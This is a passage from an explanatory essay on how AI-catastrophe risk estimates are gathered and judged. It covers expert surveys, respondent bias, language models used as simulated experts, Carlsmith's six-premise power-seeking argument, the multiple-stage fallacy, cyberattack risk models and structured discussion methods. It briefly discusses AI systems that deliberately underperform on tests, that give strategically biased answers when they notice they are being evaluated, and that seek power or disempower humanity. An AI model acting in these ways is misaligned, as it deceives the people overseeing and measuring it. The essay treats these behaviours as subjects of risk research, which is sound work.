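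The three rows for 2023 show the same population's answers to different questions. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, yet it received the higher median. Support theory predicts this pattern when a question names a specific route to disaster. AI Impacts had found the same medians, 5% and 10%, for the first two wordings in 2022. The group ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

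The safety leaders' question, unlike the others, doesn't mention AI. A nuclear war that ended civilization might count, and one attendee said most of their probability came from indirect routes of that kind. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which LEAP's question leaves out. Dividing 25% by 2% therefore doesn't measure how much more safety leaders worry.

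A difference between questions can look like a disagreement between experts. According to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), researchers there and at MIT surveyed 272 people from industry, academia, government and the community. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that these experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. But MIT FutureTech, which helped run the survey, counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, while LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths.

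LEAP also asked about a much smaller event: AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031. Multiplying medians isn't strictly valid, but the two panels may disagree far less than their headline figures suggest.

### A standing panel

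Murphy and colleagues designed LEAP to survey experts, superforecasters and the general public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents, made up of 97 policy researchers at think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people in industry. The "median expert" therefore comes from a panel with about three policy researchers for every two computer scientists. The panel's makeup seems to have mattered little so far, as the institute found only small differences between the fields in the early results.

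Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. When all three groups were asked about the smaller AI harm event, the median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. In the XPT, though, superforecasters had given extinction from AI a far lower probability than experts did. Because a group can think a smaller harm is more likely than another group does but extinction less likely, a label such as "pessimistic" only makes sense for a particular question.

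The panel can also answer the same question again later. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first such repeat, about AI's effect on society by 2040. When two surveys sample different people, the median may change because the respondents did. A standing panel reduces that problem, although people still drop out or skip a round.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about three deadlines for catastrophe in the ninth wave, each under slow and rapid progress up to 2030.

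| Deadline | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. Experts also gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 in that scenario. Some of the other questions will resolve sooner. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. The median forecasts for 2031 were $46 billion and $70 billion. Comparing these forecasts with actual losses will show whether the panel is good at forecasting cybercrime, which is some evidence about its judgment but doesn't test its forecast for catastrophe.

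### Who turns up and who replies

People choose their work partly based on what they believe. If 100 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%, the median estimate is 2%. If 50 researchers from the first group and 18 from the second attend a safety summit, the median there is 30%, even though nobody has learned anything new.

At the real summit in 2026, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and about 15% of attendees answered 70% or more. The lowest answer matched the median answer AI researchers gave to a different question in 2023. The organizers acknowledged that their sample leans toward people who had already decided these risks deserved their attention. It also leans toward people who expect AGI soon, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to make a career of AI safety.

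One critic complained that the organizers had favored a cluster of people who represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field, then encouraged them to read memos by its leading figures. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were prominent. They were arguing mainly about the survey's questions on where to spend money, but the same concern applies to its probabilities. The 25% median is useful evidence of what this community believes, but weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Those researchers may themselves be unusually optimistic if people who fear the technology avoid building it.

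Broader surveys have the opposite problem, because most people ignore them. In 2023, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and got replies from 15%. It had written to every author it could find, offered $50, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In its *FAQ* on the survey, AI Impacts argues that people with strong fears about AI did not produce the 5% median. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. People who had barely thought about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5%. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median, 10%, but were less likely than average to reply.

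These checks are good evidence against one kind of bias, but they don't show what the 85% who didn't respond think. Based on a very small informal poll, AI Impacts thought that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions. Suppose all of those people would have put the risk below 10%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. For the question wording on which 41% of respondents gave a risk of at least 10%, the share of everyone invited who would do so is then about 38%. The result would change much more if the other non-respondents also differed from the respondents.

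Some people refuse to answer because they reject the question. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied and persuaded three to answer. The three did not consistently expect capable machines to arrive later than other respondents did, but three answers are too few to show much. On conceptual claims, where doubts about the question are common, a survey could offer "I think this question is confused" as an answer and report how many people choose it. Otherwise the results leave these people out, and the median describes only those willing to give a number.

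### Expertise without feedback

Meteorologists become experts partly by forecasting the weather correctly, but nobody has a similar record on human extinction. Organizers therefore have to choose people by their publications, job titles or record on other questions. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents know AI research but, as far as anyone can tell, have no unusual skill at forecasting.

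*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists discussed whom to ask. Participants thought that useful estimates require knowledge of both a particular danger and how AI affects it, and that few people have both. They saw superforecasters as a partial substitute, but doubted that general forecasting skill would be enough to judge, for example, how much an AI model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Even if one group had a clearly better record on resolved questions, it might not be the best judge of a philosophical argument.

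Many AI researchers also don't know the arguments they are judging. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% replied. The 111 respondents also included doctoral students, professional contacts and members of a Cambridge fellowship, who made up most of the safety researchers. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, though it is the usual argument for the running example.

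Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

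Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read that research, and people with worried colleagues may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from them. The Cambridge fellows could easily have produced some of the correlation between familiarity and worry in these ways.

Field also ran an experiment in which respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned passages, then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI misuse. None had a statistically significant effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and reading an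 excerpt for a few minutes is very different from knowing a field.

Grace and colleagues found a similar link. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. The paper also reports that 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance. The 71% figure can't be right if, as stated elsewhere in the paper, both groups' median for this outcome was about 5%. The gap between 9% and 5% is safer to quote, but it has the same ambiguity about cause and effect.

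The choice of respondents may matter less for the claim about power-seeking than for the claim about catastrophe. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with two relevant statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
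| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Still, the groups seem closer on whether such drives will emerge than on how much danger would follow. AI Impacts' respondents were more doubtful about power-seeking. They estimated how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below 50%. A group's view on catastrophe is therefore a poor guide to its view on the running example, which needs its own question.

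### People who have read the same things

A large sample helps only if people make different mistakes. Suppose that everyone's error has the same spread and that the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The average of n answers is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. If ρ is 0.3, a survey of 59 people is worth about 3.2 independent opinions, and a survey of 2,778 is worth about 3.3. For questions that resolve, researchers can estimate ρ from past errors. For human extinction they can't, because they don't know what the errors are.

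There are good reasons to suspect that ρ is well above zero. The XPT's background material for participants listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, so anyone unsure what to answer could have adopted that as a respectable figure. Surveys can also draw on the same pool, as Field and AI Impacts both did with NeurIPS authors, so agreement between them is not two independent findings.

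Organizers could ask people which published estimates they had seen and whose arguments had influenced them most. They could also recruit from communities that rarely read each other's work. This would broaden the range of reasons people give, but the average estimate would still depend on how many people came from each community. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, for example, a median across both groups would mostly reflect how many skeptics and how many concerned participants the organizers had recruited.

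### Language models as respondents

Since suitable human experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers ask language models to role-play them. They give a model a role, such as an experienced malware analyst, supply the evidence a human expert would see, and ask for a probability. The model can answer hundreds of questions in minutes.

Jackson and colleagues report promising early results, with some simulated experts giving estimates that correlate highly with those of human experts or with known outcomes. Capstick and colleagues built AutoElicit, which uses a model to supply starting assumptions for a statistical analysis, and tested it on structured tasks such as classifying clinical data. Selby and colleagues found that models could supply informative assumptions and that giving them expert roles helped. But the models were biased toward situations well represented in their training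 data, and different models gave inconsistent answers. Work on cybersecurity risks has produced coherent estimates that point in a plausible direction, but nobody has shown that their absolute size is right.

A model's estimates can correlate highly with human answers and still be far from them. If experts rate three risks at 1%, 2% and 4%, and a model rates them at 10%, 20% and 40%, the correlation is perfect but the model's estimates are ten times higher. Even an exact match would be weak evidence that the model can judge these risks, because models learn from text that people wrote, including published risk estimates. A model can reproduce the 5% from the AI Impacts survey without any insight into extinction. If human experts are wrong, a good imitation of them will be wrong too. A thousand simulated experts from one model also share nearly all their sources. If the correlation between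 their errors is 0.9, they are equivalent to about 1.1 independent opinions.

Testing models on questions that resolve after their training ends would avoid the copying problem, and ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasters, provides a way to do this. As with superforecasters, though, success on short-run events wouldn't show that a model is accurate on claims that never resolve.

Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognize when someone is evaluating them and give strategically biased answers. This matters most for the running example, because a power-seeking model would have a reason to deny that models seek power.

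Simulated experts are easier to justify as a way to test the wording of questions. Before paying human experts, a researcher could ask a model for the same probability as a percentage and as "1 in X", or ask the question with and without the words "by default". If the answers differ wildly, the wording probably needs more work. This test doesn't require anyone to believe the model's probabilities, but consistent answers from a model don't guarantee that people will be equally consistent.

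## Breaking a claim into steps

A respondent who gives a single number for "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070" has to weigh the pace of AI progress, the difficulty of making AI safe and the reactions of companies and governments all at once. Decomposition separates these judgments. The researcher splits the claim into premises that together lead to it, asks for a credence in each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the answers. For premises A, B and C, the rule is

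P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This is a law of probability and holds for any claims. If the answer is wrong, the error comes from the numbers people supplied or from the choice of premises.

### Six premises about power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written while Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt of this kind. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each premise concerns what happens by 2070 and assumes that the earlier premises are true.

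| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek unintended power than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
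| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilization, so premise 6 can be true even if nobody dies. Premise 3 is that safe AI systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to use. This is close to the running example, but it doesn't cover what AI systems do "by default".

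Splitting the claim into steps does not make it scorable. Carlsmith says his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. Premise 4 comes closest to being precise enough, since people could at least argue about a damage estimate, while premise 6 is largely a question of ethics.

The product is very sensitive to small changes. Adding ten percentage points to each figure, with the last capped at 100%, gives

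0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 12.7%,

about two and a half times the original. Subtracting ten points from each gives 1.6%. It would be hard to defend 40% against 50% for premise 3, or for any of the others, so the method can't really tell a 2% risk from a 12% one. Carlsmith reports something similar. When he entered his lowest and highest reasonable figures, the result ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

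In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. Adding eight percentage points to the probability of each premise, with the same cap, would have been enough to bring the estimate above 10%. Readers can also update one step at a time. Someone who regards the first two premises as settled can set them to 100% and keep Carlsmith's other four figures, which gives an overall estimate of 9.9%.

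### Where people disagree

Twelve reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Rohin Shah assigned probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and also got 3%, as he described in the Alignment Newsletter. Later, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith reports their median answers as of May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares them with his own answers and those of three reviewers.

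| Premise | Original report | Superforecasters | Lifland | Wallace | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 10% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Safety much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 80% | 75% | 0.5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | – | 98% |
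| Overall | 5% | 1% | 30% | 2% | 0.00002% |

Wallace's overall probability is lower than Carlsmith's only because he doubts that anyone will be able to build APS systems by 2070. If they can, his figures imply a 17% chance that humanity loses power, compared with 8% on Carlsmith's, so the overall figures alone would be misleading about how worried he is.

Lifland and Thorstad differ overall by a factor of more than a million, and premises 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of 120,000. They nearly agree about when the AI systems in question will be feasible, so arguing about timelines would do little to resolve their disagreement. Thorstad thinks the argument depends on a strong form of instrumental convergence that nobody has established, which is why he gives premise 3 a probability of 0.1%.

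The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a 42% chance of all being true, against his 21%. But they gave the last three a 0.5% chance of all being true if the first three were, against his 25%. Much of this gap depends on how the world would respond after an AI system caused a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith expects such an incident to be a serious warning, though he thinks international coordination might still fail.

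Nate Soares, another reviewer, was far more pessimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so the warning would probably never come. If it did, he expects people would fail to act on it. He cites COVID-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and says it has not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He also said he was considering a higher figure for premise 5, because scenarios with a trillion dollars of damage may usually be ones where humanity loses control altogether.

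The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. Part of the difference may arise because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. They also put a 40% chance on AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance on an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together those answers imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe, though over a much longer period and without requiring all six premises.

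Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers, he found the written arguments unpersuasive, and he saw no special reason to defer to forecasters on premise 6. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Long chains of steps tend to produce low probabilities, and some critics think Carlsmith's 5% comes more from the length of his chain than from its content. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. His example was an August 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote,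 Trump had passed four of them. His chance of passing the remaining two was 25% by Silver's figures and 74% according to prediction markets.

Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages without imagining how much he would have learned from the earlier ones. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a passing fad, with a 10% chance at each stage, or a strong candidate, with a 90% chance. Each stage then looks like a coin flip when considered separately, and six coin flips give 1.6%. But the true chance of passing all six is

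0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%,

because anyone who survives a stage or two is probably the strong candidate. The correct conditional figures are 50%, 82%, 89% and then about 90% for each remaining stage. Even people who know they should condition on earlier steps tend not to go far enough, since imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.

Another cause is reluctance to give numbers near 100%. Soares points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at every step will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for n steps, whatever the claim. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares found the same tendency in himself. His answers for a three-premise version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, but his quick answers for the six-premise version multiplied to 69%.

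Carlsmith wrote the three-premise version to check whether the number of steps was biasing his answer. He assigned its premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The shorter version drops some requirements, so its result should be slightly higher than the 5.1% he got from six premises, but the difference is within his rounding. This is some evidence that the number of steps did not drive his answer, although he was already used to thinking in six premises and knew their combined probability.

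Chains also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts that his estimate is a lower bound for this reason. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, for example, or a system that doesn't meet his definition might seek power anyway. He suggested adding a percentage point or two. The full calculation is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | chain holds) × P(chain holds) + P(catastrophe | chain fails) × P(chain fails).

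If the chain has a 5.1% chance of occurring and always ends in catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% when the chain fails, the total risk is 7%. A respondent who put the risk when the chain fails at 20% would get a total of 24%, and we would learn very little about her view from her answers to the six premises.

Soares's remedy is to write a chain for survival as well. Perhaps humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% is left with a 22.5% chance of survival, so these cautious-looking numbers imply a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith objects that people might well survive without all three. This is a fair complaint about Soares's chain, and critics make the same complaint about Carlsmith's. Anyone who gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from one chain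 and 77.5% from the other has found a contradiction in their own views that they would have missed by filling in only one.

### The case for splitting anyway

Some claims require many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning while a shark eats you. It would be absurd not to multiply the probabilities of those steps. He thinks the skill is to split an argument where it naturally divides and to make any shared cause a separate premise. For Silver, that would have meant first asking whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

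Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) works. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defends the method and says that he did condition each step on the earlier ones. He concedes that this is hard to do well and that an early version of his model had so many catch-all categories that "other reasons" alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he notes that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps by estimating each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. He argues that two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails. One commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This doesn't settle whether the method works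 for AI catastrophe, where there are no comparable data on how often each step is completed.

Guessing the total directly can also go wrong. According to *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), people allegedly fail to multiply when they judge a chain of independent events as a whole. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, which is lower than most people would guess. Respondents to an undivided question also have little to go on except general optimism or dread. Mood can still affect their answers when the question is split, as Carlsmith's own 1% to 10% shows, but other people can then see which premise it affected.

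*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the opposite problem, where listing many alternative routes to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability. For example, ten independent routes at 5% each give about a 40% chance that at least one occurs. Support theory predicts much the same inflation.

Considering one related event can change a forecast. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes an expert who first puts an outcome at 10%, then considers a related event and gives new answers that imply 13%. For example, she might assign the event a 20% chance, and the outcome a 45% chance if the event happens and 5% if it doesn't, which makes 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 5% = 13%. Conditional trees use the same calculation. It includes the cases where the event doesn't happen, so it doesn't leave out other routes to the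 outcome.

People also divide up problems differently. One respondent may treat "institutional competence" as a single factor that affects several steps, while another considers each institution separately. Making both use the same premises can hide the real disagreement, so the post suggests that they assign probabilities to each other's premises.

As with a list of causes, a researcher can ask for the total first, then the parts, and let respondents reconcile them. With a chain of steps, she should also ask for the risk if any step fails. Good Judgment did part of this by asking its superforecasters whether the product of their step probabilities differed from their direct estimate. The gap can be large. Kokotajlo, a reviewer who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44% but an overall probability of 65%.

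### Risk models with measured inputs

Carlsmith's six numbers all came from his own judgment. Some risk analysts now build much longer chains and connect parts of them to tests of AI systems. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe such a method and apply it to cyberattacks. They estimate yearly damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

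If 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $2 million of damage per success, the expected total is $100 million a year. The modeler breaks the success rate into steps too. If an attacker must break in and then install malicious code, the modeler multiplies the probabilities of the two steps. If there are two independent ways to break in, with chances of 20% and 30%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%.

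The analysts first estimate each number for a world without AI assistance, using past incidents where they can. Then they choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, that resembles the step. They rank its tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts to imagine an AI model that can reliably solve it but nothing harder, and to estimate the probability that a criminal group with access to that model would complete the step. They draw a curve through the answers to relate benchmark scores to probabilities. When a company releases a new model, anyone can test it on the benchmark and read the new probability off the curve.

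The experts follow the IDEA protocol, in which they make individual estimates, discuss them, and then estimate again. They give a best guess and a range for each number. A computer repeatedly picks one expert, draws a value from each of that expert's ranges and calculates the damage. Each run uses only one expert's ranges to avoid combining assumptions that no single expert holds. Together, the runs produce a spread of possible damage.

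Only the benchmark score is a measurement of the AI system. The choice of benchmark, the curve and the list of steps depend on judgment. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This shows that he was paying attention and could spot a number that looked wrong, but not that the other nine were right. A single model can also take experts up to a month of part-time work.

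More steps do not always make a model more accurate. A narrow question is easier to answer and to match with a benchmark, but an expert asked a broad one, such as "Will a nation-state get in?", can draw on everything she knows about past break-ins, including methods the modeler forgot to list. Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step when the choice of sub-steps would add more error than it removes. They also leave out the "leak" term analysts normally include for unlisted routes, so their models, like Carlsmith's chain, do not count those routes.

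Correlation between parameters is also a problem. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. Most modelers assume independence because estimating so many relationships is impractical. But an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Murray and colleagues condition each step on the success of earlier ones, but they don't link the success rate to the number of attackers, which would presumably grow if attacks became easier. Suppose 100 attempts with a 5% success rate and 1,000 attempts with a 20% success rate are equally likely. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives about 69 successful attacks, but the correct expectation is 102.5.

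Testers may also underestimate what an AI system can do because they didn't try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed. Every probability that depends on the benchmark would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter once modelers include it.

They model only a handful of the 560 scenarios that their categories of attacker, target and attack type produce. They warn that their method probably understates the danger when a few extreme events cause most of the damage. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current models give lower bounds for reasons like these. A lower bound can help a company decide which defense to build first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

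Some parts of these models can be tested. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. One of their models also predicts a substantial rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI systems master the BountyBench benchmark, and security firms should be able to see whether that happens.

There is much less evidence for checking estimates of loss-of-control risk. There is no AI-free baseline, no close historical parallel and no standard catalog of steps like the one cybersecurity analysts use. To estimate a probability for the running example, a modeler could measure how AI systems behave in tests, but would have to rely on judgment for nearly everything that connects those tests to the claim.

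## Running a structured discussion

Splitting a claim into steps shows two people where they disagree, but not why. A discussion can spread evidence that only one person has and reveal that two people read the question differently. It can also lead people to agree for bad reasons, because they tend to defer to whoever is most senior or sounds most certain. Organizers have tried several procedures to get the benefits of discussion without this deference.

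### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, each expert privately answers a questionnaire and writes down their reasons. A facilitator removes the names, summarizes the answers and the arguments, including those behind unusual answers, and sends the summary to everyone. The experts then revise their answers or keep them. The facilitator repeats this until the answers settle or a fixed number of rounds is complete. Because nobody knows who wrote what, junior researchers can contradict famous ones, and the famous ones can change their minds without embarrassment. The method is slow, with three rounds typically taking three to four months.

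Most Delphi studies seek consensus, but a variant called the Policy Delphi is designed to bring out disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes one from mid-2024 with 29 European AI experts that used the first of its two rounds to identify the issues that divided them most. Bringing out disagreement is probably the better aim for a conceptual claim such as the running example, because the participants' reasons are more useful than a number they can all accept.

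The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Murray and colleagues used for their cyberattack models, has people make an estimate, discuss the question, and then estimate again. The organizer aggregates only the second estimates, and participants don't have to agree. Estimating before the discussion stops the first speaker from setting the range for everyone else, and the discussion gives people a chance to notice that they have understood a term differently.

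In the IDEA protocol, experts give a range and a best guess, and to reduce overconfidence they also state how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. The stated confidence also makes ranges comparable, because an expert who is 50% sure of "10 to 50 attacks" is far more uncertain than one who is 90% sure of it.

### The persuasion tournament

The XPT's 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. They then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's summary of the arguments and could revise their forecasts once more. This order gave each group time to develop its best arguments before meeting the other. The Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

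The discussion lasted four months and left a wide gap over AI.

| AI risk by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The experts and superforecasters also disagreed about risks other than AI. One commenter noted that the experts put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The gap was widest for AI in percentage points, but in relative terms it was almost as wide for nuclear extinction. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so part of the disagreement was probably about how fragile civilization is.

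Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a psychological explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of an embarrassing score. They think this makes the result less puzzling than it would be if participants had weighed evidence like ideal reasoners. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

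The overestimate suggests that these participants misjudged the group's views. The other finding is weaker evidence, because someone who honestly expects disaster only once AI systems far surpass humans would also forecast a few unremarkable years followed by a high risk.

Participants had more mundane explanations. Discussion took place mostly in written comments, and one person recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. His team had about a dozen members, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. A commenter also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which meant that many of the people who were supposed to persuade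 the others had left.

### Eleven against eleven

The smaller adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 dealt with several of these complaints. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 "skeptics" from the XPT, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10%.

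The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Extinction counted, as did a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. Skeptics and concerned participants argued on a moderated forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarize the other's view before looking for questions that might settle the disagreement. The organizers paid participants by the hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

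| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved toward each other, but the arguments explain little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, just before the project started. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and another had decided that AI might take over without causing an existential catastrophe. The sixth gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected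 a typo. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it would be wrong to say the skeptics as a group became more worried.

### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the disagreement might have lasted: the two sides did not understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about matters well beyond AI.

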